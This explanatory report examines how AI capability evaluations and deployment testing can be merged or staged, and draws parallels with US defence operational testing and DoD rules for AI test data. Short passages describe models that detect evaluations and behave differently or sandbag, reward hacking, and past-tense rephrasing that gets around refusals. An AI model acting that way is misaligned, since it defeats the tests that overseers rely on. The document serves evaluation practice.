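# Combining developer capability evaluation with deployment testing of AI systems

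## What each kind of test measures, and how information is lost

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them to learn what a model can do, including things it should never do for a customer, and how the product built on it will behave once people use it. A developer capability evaluation, run by or for the developer, tests what the model can do, usually under controlled conditions and with effort to draw out its best performance. Deployment testing examines how the complete system behaves with its intended users, tools, safeguards and setting, shortly before or during real use. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that a company uses to prevent harm. Both kinds of test take time and money, so a developer may wonder whether it could combine them, or run them in stages, and still learn what separate tests would have shown.

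Suppose a company is preparing an assistant that drafts replies for a bank's clerks. A capability evaluation might put a thousand difficult financial questions to the bare model and let it try each one several times. A deployment test might give fifty clerks the finished assistant for two weeks and examine the letters that went out to customers. The usual differences are these:

| | Developer capability evaluation | Deployment testing |
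|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | The model, often with a simple test program around it | The whole system: model, instructions, tools, filters, interface |
| Inputs | Tasks that testers choose, often hard or hostile ones | Requests that arise in ordinary work |
| Users | Often none; a script or an expert supplies the prompts | The intended users, or people like them |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or switched off | Switched on, as in the product |
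| Effort to draw out performance | High: tuned prompts, repeated attempts, extra computing | Whatever effort users normally make |
| Who runs it | The developer, or an outside evaluator working with it | The developer, the organisation using the system, or outside testers with access to the setting |

Few real tests match a column exactly. Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, can target a bare model or a finished product. NIST, the US standards institute, places it between model testing, which confirms claimed capabilities, and field testing, which examines how people engage with AI in regular use. It is also unclear when a system counts as released. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count a system as deployed once it is at least partly operational, so the trial with fifty clerks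 would already qualify.

Effort matters in a capability evaluation because the test is supposed to find something close to the upper limit of what a model can do, which a determined user might later reach. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says testers can miss this limit by allowing the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have in later use. It adds that even an accurate measurement of the limit does not measure risk, because it covers only what the model can do.

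Speech recognition illustrates the difference between testing a model and testing a whole system. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that speech recognition systems perform worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A tester can measure that gap with only the model and some recordings. Whether the gap distorts a court case depends on how the court uses the transcripts and whether the errors enter the official record, so finding out requires observing the court.

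### Merging and staging

A developer can combine the two kinds of test by merging or staging them. Merging means running one test event for both purposes, or pooling the results of several tests into one figure. Staging means running separate test events in a set order, usually with a decision between them.

Two kinds of test can share an event without losing information, but pooling their results into one figure loses it. If the fifty clerks also work through some of the difficult questions, the company avoids running a second event, and it can keep all the information by filing the two sets of records separately. If it adds up all the errors and reports one percentage, nobody who has only that percentage can recover the separate results. NIST (2025) took an approach between these two, combining model testing, red teaming and field testing in a branching tree of measurements, which it offers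 as a transparent way to summarise unlike data.

However, a single run can't have safeguards both on and off, or give the model both one attempt and twenty. A combined test therefore needs separate, labelled runs to measure both what the model can do and how the deployed system behaves. Testing in stages avoids this conflict, but the model may change between stages.

### The failure rate in use

A single relation underlies most of what can go right or wrong here. Divide the uses of a system into situations, and write p(s) for the share of real uses that fall in situation s and f(s) for the failure rate within it. The overall failure rate in use is then

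F = Σ p(s) × f(s)

where the sum runs over all situations and the shares add up to 1. A developer's test produces a figure of the same form with different weights, because testers choose how many tasks of each sort to include.

If an assistant fails on 1% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. If 95% of real use is routine, the failure rate in use is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. The assistant is equally good in both cases, but the test figure is more than five times as high because hard tasks make up 50% of the test and only 5% of real use.

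The mix of tasks can also change which of two systems looks better. A rival that fails on 2% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones would fail less often on the even test (6% against 10.5%) but more often in use (2.4% against 1.95%). *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), a study of methods for retrieving skills for AI agents, reports a similar effect with real data. Changing the weights of the task types put a different method in first place, although the predictions stayed the same.

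Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, derive a limit on how far a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a common score, can misstate the overall gap between two models when its mix of difficulty differs from the intended one. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure the distance between the two mixes by how much weight would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one into the other. The limit is that distance multiplied by the steepest rate at which the difference between the two models changes with difficulty. If the true gap is larger than the limit, the benchmark is certain to rank the models correctly. Of the 25 benchmarks they analysed, 10 were at least 0.10 from an even spread of difficulty. An even spread is their default for evaluators who know nothing about the intended mix, so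 this count doesn't directly measure how far the benchmarks are from anyone's actual use.

When testers have recorded results separately for each situation, they can easily recalculate the average for a different mix of situations. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compares programs that decide which AI model should handle a request. It keeps success rates separate for four benchmarks and recalculates the overall rate under five mixtures of traffic, with no new experiments. The best program led under all five, but its expected success rate ranged from 38.5% to 74.8%, a difference that would matter to a buyer and that a single average would have hidden.

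A pooled score can't be corrected this way. Suppose the company with the bank's assistant recorded only the 10.5% and that half the tasks were hard. The two failure rates must then add up to 21%, but neither is known separately, so the failure rate in use could be anywhere from 1.05% to 19.95%.

Reweighting also cannot reveal the failure rate in a situation that nobody tested. If 2% of real requests come in a language that no tester spoke, the failure rate there could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the overall estimate of 1.95% becomes a range from about 1.9% to 3.9%. Repeating the old questions does not narrow that range. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for difficulty. If a model improves only within a stretch of the difficulty scale no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, no statistical test can guarantee detecting the improvement better than chance, however many times evaluators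 rerun the questions.

An uneven test can still be worthwhile, because it tells the company far more about hard tasks with little loss of precision overall. With 1,000 trials in the real proportions, the company would see only 50 hard tasks, and the standard error on the 20% failure rate would be nearly 6 percentage points. With 500 hard tasks, it drops below 2 points. After reweighting, the estimate for real use is almost as precise as it would be with the real proportions (a standard error of 0.43 points instead of 0.42). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company OpenAI, proposes the same approach for rare misbehaviour, skewing the sample towards cases where it is likely and then correcting for the skew.

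All of these corrections assume that f(s) is the same in the test as in use. A hard question must be as hard for the tested model as for the released one, and both must have the same tools and safeguards. Most of the ways information is lost make this strong assumption false.

### Five ways to lose information

Averaging unlike quantities removes the breakdown by situation that reweighting needs. The type of average can also let a few tasks dominate the score. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a benchmark of 498 programming tasks whose official score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average in which very low values count heavily. The ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, depending on the entry, and in one entry a single task carried a third. A difference in rank on such a benchmark may reflect broad ability or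 a few near-total failures, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

A developer who adjusts a model until it passes a test lowers the failure rate on that test's questions, but the rate on similar questions from customers may hardly change. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this as overfitting to leaderboards, the public rankings of models, and also warns that scores come out too high when test material leaks into training data. Developers can guard against both problems with a test set they never see. Deployment tests are also open to overfitting. If the company corrects its assistant in response to the clerks' complaints, the old two weeks of records cannot establish how well the corrected version will serve other clerks.

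That correction also changes the model between stages, which causes a separate loss of information because a test result applies to a particular version. Between one stage and the next, a developer may continue training, choose a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in its training), rewrite the standing instructions or replace a filter, and any of these can shift f(s). Rerunning the first test on the new version can fail to detect the shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which researchers adjusted models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

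Safeguards can hide what a model can do. If a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses 95% of the requests, a test of the safeguarded system records 3% success. A much weaker model that never refuses but can complete only 3% of the tasks gets the same score. The first model poses a much greater risk if somebody finds a way around the refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough. Companies' published safety frameworks commonly address this by requiring a capability evaluation before the company adds its safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. A merged test with safeguards on throughout would not measure the model's capability without them.

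The last loss of information comes from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected evaluations, so they may behave differently under test than in use. A model might behave better than usual, making misconduct look rarer than it is, or it might perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. In both cases f(s) differs between test and use even when the request, version and safeguards are the same, and a developer cannot correct for the difference using a record sorted by type of task. More realistic inputs help, and real users supply them.

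### What a clean test proves

Testers often finish with no failures at all. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, and there is a simple way to calculate how weak. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact upper limit at 95% confidence, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After a thousand trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. At 30, the rule gives 10%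 and the exact limit is 9.5%.

The limit applies only to the mix of tasks that the testers sampled. A thousand clean trials in the bank's real proportions include 50 hard tasks, so for hard tasks alone the rule allows a failure rate of up to 6%. The trials must also be independent, and AI test questions often are not. A thousand variations on ten questions provide much less evidence than a thousand separate questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that programming tasks from the same codebase may share features that move every model's results together.

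A test also counts only the failures that somebody notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who are told that no serious harm occurred to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If an automatic grader catches only half of an AI system's failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Very rare failures are hard to measure by simulating deployment. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have roughly a one in ten chance of containing it, and finding no failures would only put the rate below three in a million, thirty times the true value. A developer would need about thirty million conversations without a failure to lower that upper limit to one in ten million. It makes more sense to look for such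 failures with hard and hostile prompts, which are more likely to cause them, although this doesn't measure how often they occur in deployment.

### Before release and after it

Williams and colleagues draw the same distinction for pre-release tests in general. Some stress a model in situations that will rarely arise. Others are meant to help estimate how often known misbehaviour will occur, and deliberately difficult prompts are poorly suited to that. Schwartz and colleagues similarly divide the work between red teaming, which identifies failures, and field testing, which determines their extent in regular use.

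Monitoring after release adds information that laboratories don't have. Rao and colleagues describe three purposes for it: checking that a system works reliably in real conditions, tracking unforeseen outputs and gradual change, and finding unexpected consequences of using the system in new settings. They argue for it in part because AI models can answer the same input differently on different occasions, and because controlled tests leave out the variety of real interactions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

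In the formula, deployment data probably improves the weights, p(s), the most. Before release, p(s) is a forecast based on an earlier product or guesswork. Ziosi and colleagues sort the data available after release into records of where organisations have installed a model, records of how people use the applications, and reports of incidents and wider effects. Usage records supply the actual share of each situation, and incident reports can reveal situations missing from the list. Medicine also needs data from after release, for the same reasons. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that volunteers in drug trials may differ from patients at large, and that small or short trials can miss rare harms.

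Monitoring is still a poor substitute for the earlier tests. It detects failures only after users have encountered them. Its data are also patchy, because much of the reporting is voluntary and, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, rarely follows a common standard. Because the bank's assistant runs with safeguards on, a year of uneventful records would show little about what the underlying model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

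## Military procurement: separate developmental and operational testers

Since 1983, different officials in the US Department of Defense have overseen two kinds of weapons test. A developmental test shows whether a system meets its specifications. An operational test, held in the field under realistic conditions, shows whether typical users can fight with the system effectively. These roughly correspond to capability evaluation and deployment testing, although a developmental test doesn't look for the upper limit of what a weapon can do. The military case also raises the question, left out of the failure-rate formula, of who chooses the situations to test and who judges the results.

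### The legal split

Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, printed in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defines operational test and evaluation as field testing weapons, equipment, munitions or their key components "under realistic combat conditions" and evaluating the results. The purpose is to determine whether the items are effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". Under the section, the President appoints a civilian Director of Operational Test and Evaluation with the Senate's consent. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The Director may advise on developmental testing but can't be responsible for it.

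Under Section 4171, whose current text appears in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, a major weapon programme can't go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until it has completed its initial operational test. An assessment based only on computer models, simulations or programme documents doesn't count as an operational test. The Director must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before the test begins, and decides how many units the department buys for it. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirms that the items are effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees of Congress must receive this report, in exactly the form the Secretary received it, before the department can make its final decision on full-rate production.

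The Director cannot veto production, however. The department must wait for the Director's report, but it can proceed even if the report is unfavourable. It can also put a weapon into use before the final decision, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable. The Director's strongest power is over the test plan, because operational testing cannot begin without the Director's written approval of the plan, and full-rate production cannot begin without the testing.

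The same law bars the manufacturer's employees from helping conduct the operational test, except to the extent that the department plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. The exception makes sense because if company mechanics will repair a helicopter in the field, a test without them would be unrealistic. A contractor that helped develop the system also can't help set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the results. According to the notes on live-fire testing in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the ban on contractor staff dates from 1986, and Congress added the exception a year later.

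Before 1983, a single deputy director in the US Defense Department's research and engineering organisation oversaw all testing, according to the *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a committee of experts that advises the department. The organisation that developed weapons therefore also supervised the tests of whether they worked. After a series of scandals, Congress moved operational testing from that organisation to a new office. The scandals included the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5.

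Developmental testing has had less stable protection. According to the board, Congress gave it a dedicated official with legal duties in 2009, but it lost that legal authority in 2018, when the department's acquisition office split in two.

### One programme, from contractor tests to production

Take a new army helicopter that costs enough to count as a major programme. The threshold is more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. DAU's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a guide from the department's Defense Acquisition University, and the two statutes divide the work roughly as follows:

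| Test | Who plans it | Who runs it | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor tests | The manufacturer, under the programme's master plan | The manufacturer | The programme manager, with help from the chief developmental tester |
| Government developmental tests | The chief developmental tester and a lead government test organisation | Government test centres | The chief developmental tester, for the programme manager |
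| Live-fire tests | The programme's testers, with the Director's approval | Army testers | The Director's office oversees the work; the Secretary of Defense reports to Congress |
| Initial operational test | The army's operational test agency, with the Director's approval | The agency, with ordinary soldiers as crews | The agency and, separately, the Director |

The programme manager, who is in charge of developing and buying the helicopter, appoints the chief developmental tester. Before testing starts, a working group writes the master plan, which lists each phase's objectives, the conditions for entering and leaving it, and the production decisions that will depend on the results.

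The manufacturer's engineers might begin by running engines on a stand and flying prototypes. Government testers then measure speed, range and lift against the contract. Operational testers also make early assessments during this phase, but expert test pilots may be flying the aircraft and company engineers may be repairing it. If the results are good enough, the department approves low-rate production, a decision called Milestone C.

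The initial operational test takes place only then. It uses production aircraft, or ones that closely represent them, and soldiers like those who will fly and maintain the aircraft. A helicopter that meets every specification could still do badly in this test, for instance if ordinary crews can't keep enough of the fleet in repair. After the Director's report reaches Congress, a senior acquisition official decides whether to begin full-rate production.

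In live-fire testing, testers fire real or similar munitions at the helicopter to see how well it protects its crew. The law requires this testing early enough in development for engineers to correct any design fault before the programme leaves low-rate production. Section 4171 has no such requirement for the operational test, which may begin when the factory is already producing aircraft with the fault.

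### Integrated testing

The department has a method for sharing tests without sharing the verdict. Integrated testing means planning one test event so that developmental and operational testers can both use its data, each evaluating it independently. DAU's guide sets out the steps:

1. The programme manager forms a planning group early in the programme. Its members represent everyone who will produce or use test data, including engineers, both kinds of tester and the eventual users.
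2. The manager lists the decisions ahead and the information each one needs. The resulting table, the Integrated Decision Support Key, shows what the department already knows about the system, what it still has to learn, and by when.
3. Developmental and operational testers decide together which of those needs a shared event can meet, and enter them in a common test matrix.
4. Each side then writes its own evaluation framework. The chief developmental tester connects the data to technical requirements, and the operational test agency connects the same data to questions about missions.
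5. The testers run the shared events in conditions as close to operational use as they can manage, and each side evaluates the data for itself.

Suppose the helicopter has to fly from a high airfield in hot weather, where the thin air reduces lift. Developmental testers can use one flight to check whether the engines deliver the power in the contract, and operational testers can use the same flight to check whether a crew can land a full squad and leave again. However, if an expert test pilot is at the controls, the operational testers learn little about typical crews. They have to ask for an ordinary crew before the flight, because analyzing the records later can't show how one would have performed. The method therefore starts with both groups planning the test together, rather than one handing over its data afterwards.

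Integrated testing can reduce the amount of separate testing, but under the ordinary rules a major programme must still undergo an initial operational test, which its own managers don't control, before full-rate production. For decisions that don't legally require that test, such as starting low-rate production, DAU's guide allows the operational test agency to reach conclusions from integrated test data if the testers have planned and run the events well.

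### Separate testers or continuous testing

The main reason for separate testers is conflict of interest. If a helicopter fails its tests, the programme manager loses time and money, and the manufacturer may lose the production contract. Without falsifying any results, either could make the measured failure rate far too low by choosing mild weather, experienced pilots and an enemy who doesn't jam the radio. An independent official who has to approve the test plan can insist on night flights and jamming.

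Those who favour a continuum of testing worry more about delay. The Defense Science Board describes a gap, sometimes of years, between the department setting a weapon's requirements and the final operational assessment. Developmental testers check a helicopter, for example, against the original requirements, while operational testers check whether it can survive against the current enemy. If enemy missiles have improved in the meantime, the helicopter can meet its requirements and still fail the operational test. Redesigning it then costs much more than it would have earlier. Separate tests can also duplicate each other, with two organisations paying for similar flights to learn much the same thing. The board's terms of reference included looking for such waste.

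These arguments conflict less in practice than they seem to. Late discovery of problems is a good reason to bring in operational testers and realistic conditions sooner, but not to let the programme manager judge the outcome. However, operational testers who have spent three years suggesting improvements will partly be judging their own advice, and engineers may have tuned the design to the trials those testers kept running. A final test with new crews and unfamiliar missions guards against both problems.

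In August 2024 the board recommended moving from testing tied to purchasing milestones to continuous development and testing, along with continuous assessment of adversaries' capabilities. Testing would begin before a formal programme exists and continue through training and operations, because the department learns much about a system's performance after the official tests end. The board drew partly on commercial practice, in which teams build, test, gather feedback and revise, and products such as cars and phones transmit data about their own condition while in use. It acknowledged that industry's willingness to accept early failures often conflicts with the department's more structured engineering process.

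Congress had also wanted the board to consider putting developmental and operational testing under one oversight office. The board's summary recommends "refining" the roles of the existing oversight organisations, which falls short of a call to merge them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the same problem the following year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models that stay linked to the real product, and collecting users' feedback throughout. The department's policies for software and urgent purchases included parts of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding, largely did not. Those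 two routes account for most of the department's weapons spending.

GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025. The first was to have both developmental and operational testers contribute to a programme's acquisition strategy, the plan for how the department will develop and buy the system. This would involve them before the contract and schedule determined how much testing was possible. The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required the navy's testers to include continuing user feedback in their plans. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and some of the promised policy changes weren't due until the end of 2027 or later.

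GAO's comparison shows that the policies differ from commercial practice, but it didn't measure whether involving testers early produces better weapons. Companies also have a check that the army lacks, because their customers can usually buy from somebody else.

### A pathway without the separate test

Congress went further than either body in section 218 of a law of 18 December 2025, which PolicyRisk prints in its notes to section 4171. The section requires the department to create an alternative pathway for programmes that the Secretary designates, and for new programmes involving software and certain hardware. Each programme's military service writes one strategy that combines developmental and operational testing under a single set of objectives. A programme that combines its testing this way is exempt from the initial operational test.

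The Director still independently evaluates the data for any programme the office oversees, and has unrestricted access to the raw records, which the government must own. The service can use the manufacturer's data, with a process for checking it independently if needed. However, the Director can no longer demand a particular test plan or require approval before testing starts.

Under the new pathway, the Director therefore still evaluates the results independently but no longer controls the test. The Director's staff can use the raw data to reweight the results for a more realistic mix of conditions, but only for conditions that somebody tested. If the army doesn't test a helicopter at night, the Director can report the omission but can't require the army to run the test.

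Whether the trade is worthwhile probably depends on the system. Software changes so often that a single test before full production may cover a version that no longer exists a few months later, so continuous data would be more useful. A helicopter's airframe changes slowly and is expensive to rebuild, so the older arrangement is more useful there. The pathway is too new to have a track record, and its terms may change. Bill Sponsor's contents list for the Senate's next defence bill includes a section on improving it.

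### The cuts of May 2025

Continuous evaluation also requires the Director's staff to follow a programme's data throughout its life, whereas previously they could concentrate on a plan, a test and a report. The department had already cut that staff severely by the time Congress created the new pathway.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cut in a memorandum dated 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The office would keep 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel. It would lose its contractor support within seven days, though it could request some back after 60 days. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year but gave no calculation.

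A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) published the office's authorised civilian posts by area. Added together, they fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The group covering space and strategic weapons fell from 14 posts to 3, then rose to 9, while the land warfare group fell from 19 to 4 and rose only to 5.

Sources disagree about how many staff the Pentagon's testing office had before the cut. Warren's letter cites GAO's briefing slides for a figure of 126 civilian posts, while Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, 12 of them military. Both say the order left 30 civilian posts, so the cut was large by either count, though its exact size is uncertain.

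The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that GAO's reasons for the drop included completed tests, cancelled or merged programmes, and the office's judgement that some programmes no longer needed oversight, so we can't assume that fewer staff explain the whole drop.

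GAO concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. When work on a support contract stopped, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They also feared that the military services might use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts.

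These figures don't measure test quality. The services' own agencies run the operational tests, so a smaller supervising office doesn't necessarily mean fewer flights or easier missions, and the list may be shorter partly because some programmes had finished testing. GAO found an increased risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults but, as Military Times points out, didn't confirm that this had happened. Much of the evidence about the effects of shrinking the office comes from its own staff, who know the work best but have an interest in the office's size.

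The department's case is no better documented. In a letter that cites GAO, Warren complained that by May 2026 the department had provided no justification for the reorganisation, and she asked who calculated the $300 million. Stronger evidence on either side would come from comparing the faults operational testers reported with those troops later found, for programmes tested before and after the cut. That comparison will take years because many of the weapons haven't reached the troops yet.

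Congress has tried to restore some of the office's resources. Changes made in December 2025, which appear in the current version of section 139 in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, require the Secretary to request a sufficient budget for the office and let the Director bring in staff from federally funded research centres. They also newly require the Director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. The section still makes the Director independent of acquisition officials, and the two provisions could conflict when a test might delay a programme.

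Outsiders now have a harder time checking the office's work. On 30 July 2026 the Director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on weapons testing (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of US vulnerabilities. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded the reports' return, and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes online publication as a legal obligation. Section 139 requires the Director to give Congress a version that needs no protection, but doesn't mention a website. Members of Congress should therefore still receive the findings, but researchers without a military access card can no longer read the reports on the office's website.

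## Military AI: shared and withheld test data

An AI developer that obtains the test images in advance can train its model on them, which gives it a much larger advantage than the modest one a helicopter maker gains by learning the route of a test flight. Testers of military AI therefore have to control who sees the test data, as well as who runs and judges the test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for this in operational and live-fire tests.

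The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. It excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The department plans to update the manual once test procedures for those kinds of AI have matured.

The old sequence of developmental testing followed by operational testing suits even simpler AI poorly. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the air force, the clear division between the two stages worked well for most of the service's weapons for 70 years but fails for AI. An AI model is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data, so the air force would have to keep monitoring, retraining and retesting it.

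### Four sets of images

Suppose a company builds a small drone with a camera and an image classifier, a model that labels the vehicles below as tanks, lorries or cars. A soldier watches the labelled video and decides what to report. The manual divides the classifier's data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it | What an operational tester can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer teaches the model with it | Developer, with access for testers | Which conditions the model has already met, but no measure of operational performance |
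| Validation | The developer checks progress and adjusts the training settings | Developer, with access for testers | How the developer tuned the model |
| Test | Both sides measure the finished model's abilities and limits | Developer and testers | Accuracy for that version in those conditions |
| Independent test | Testers measure performance in realistic and unfamiliar conditions | Testers only | Fresh results on images the developer has never seen |

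Sharing the test set lets the company and the government score the classifier on the same images, so a disagreement about its accuracy can't come from using different ones. However, the company can also keep adjusting the classifier until it does well on those images. The independent set guards against this because it shares no images with the other three sets and the company never receives it. The programme manager sets up a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data, and the operational testers work with the agent to withhold the independent set.

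Withheld images make a poor test if they resemble the training images too closely. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30% of the training data for tests and giving part of that share to outside testers. If the company took all its pictures over a desert, the outside testers' pictures would show desert too, and the classifier could score 95% on them and still fail in snow. The guidebook also requires new kinds of examples and allows for faulty inputs. For the drone, the testers might photograph tanks under snow or camouflage nets, sometimes through a dirty lens. They would also have to keep all the frames from one flight in the same set, since two frames taken a second apart are almost identical.

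A withheld set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the company submits 20 versions of the classifier, all 90% accurate, and the testers tell the company which one scored best on 400 withheld images. The standard error of each score is 1.5 percentage points, so the best score would be nearly 3 points too high on average, by chance. This assumes that the versions make unrelated errors, but versions of one model usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller. The manual expects the independent set to grow over time, and adding new images after each round would help.

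Operational testers can still reuse a great deal of earlier data. Under the manual, they should use all relevant data as fully as they can, including results from the manufacturer's tests and the developmental tests. For the drone, they could reuse the classifier's accuracy on the shared test set and the battery life and camera sharpness measured in earlier flights. They would need new results from the withheld images and from missions flown by ordinary soldiers. If the company retrained the classifier after the earlier flights, the camera figures would still be valid, but the testers would have to measure accuracy again.

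### From the model to its operators

Testing starts with the model alone. Training the same model twice on the same images can produce two different classifiers, so a test result applies only to the trained version tested, not to the training method.

The manual calls for several measures because accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them tanks. The classifier finds 90 of the tanks and wrongly labels 30 other vehicles as tanks. It classifies 960 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 96%. Its recall, the share of real tanks it found, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its "tank" labels that were right, is only 75%.

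Testers then examine the classifier inside the drone. Engineers may have to compress it to run on the drone's small processor, and testers following the manual consider whether compression changes its behavior. They also examine how the classifier interacts with the drone's other parts, such as a camera that shakes in the wind, and the consequences of an error.

The soldier is the last part of the system, and operational testers examine whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time. If the drone's operators accept every label, a quarter of the tanks they report will be something else, but if they check each label against the video, they may catch most of these errors and fall behind. Testers can't find out from images alone which will happen.

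Testing continues after the drone enters service. The programme needs a plan for monitoring it and criteria for when to run new operational tests. A new kind of enemy netting would be a good reason to retest. Testers also have to support methods for detecting drift, a gradual change in the inputs, and for returning to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) may also keep AI programmes under oversight until the updated test process is proven, according to the office's question-and-answer page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*.

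### Earlier and continuous testing

The department published two guidebooks on AI and autonomy in 2025. They offer advice to developmental testers, whereas the manual binds operational ones.

The February guidebook's main advice is to involve testers from the start, because developers train a model many times before they settle on one. Contracts are another reason to involve them early. Under the manual, testers should help the programme manager negotiate access to the developer's datasets, models and training methods. The Department of Defense warns in the guidebook that standard contract terms may not count an AI model as "software", or its training and test images as "data". If testers arrive after the company has signed, the government may have no right to see the model or the images.

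The guidebook also recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Helicopter testers can fly at a few speeds and heights and estimate the results in between, because performance usually changes smoothly. A classifier's output can change abruptly after a tiny change in the image, so its worst failures may lie between the tested points. Testers could estimate average performance from a random sample of images. To search for the worst case, they could use a program that kept changing the shadows and the camera angle, choosing each new image based on earlier results, until the classifier misclassified a tank as a lorry.

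The guidebook summarises the test frameworks of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI. They cover the model, its integration into the larger system, its human users, and its performance in realistic missions. The office wants testers to let operational users try the AI early and often, and to assess the quality of training with typical soldiers rather than engineers or hand-picked crews. It also suggests fielding a system in phases, for example with selected users first, and setting performance thresholds in advance that would trigger an intervention.

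Continuous testing makes schedules harder to predict because nobody knows beforehand how many times the developer will have to retrain the model. The guidebook deals with this by marking each planned test as a single event, a repeated event or a near-continuous check. According to the frameworks, AI also needs more test resources than older systems, and many programmes lack the time, money or staff.

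The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It addresses testing throughout a system's life, from the manufacturer's tests to those done after the military has accepted it. If a drone chose its own route, more of the responsibility for safety would move from the soldier to the drone's designers, developers and testers. The guidebook therefore recommends repeated rounds of testing as a machine's abilities grow.

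### The gap for generative AI

Neither guidebook gives testers of generative AI an equivalent of the manual. The February guidebook describes such testing as at an early stage and leaves fuller treatment to later editions. It covers some reinforcement learning, including "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. The September guidebook excludes commercial systems not intended for military use and decision aids that don't act physically, so it doesn't cover most chatbots.

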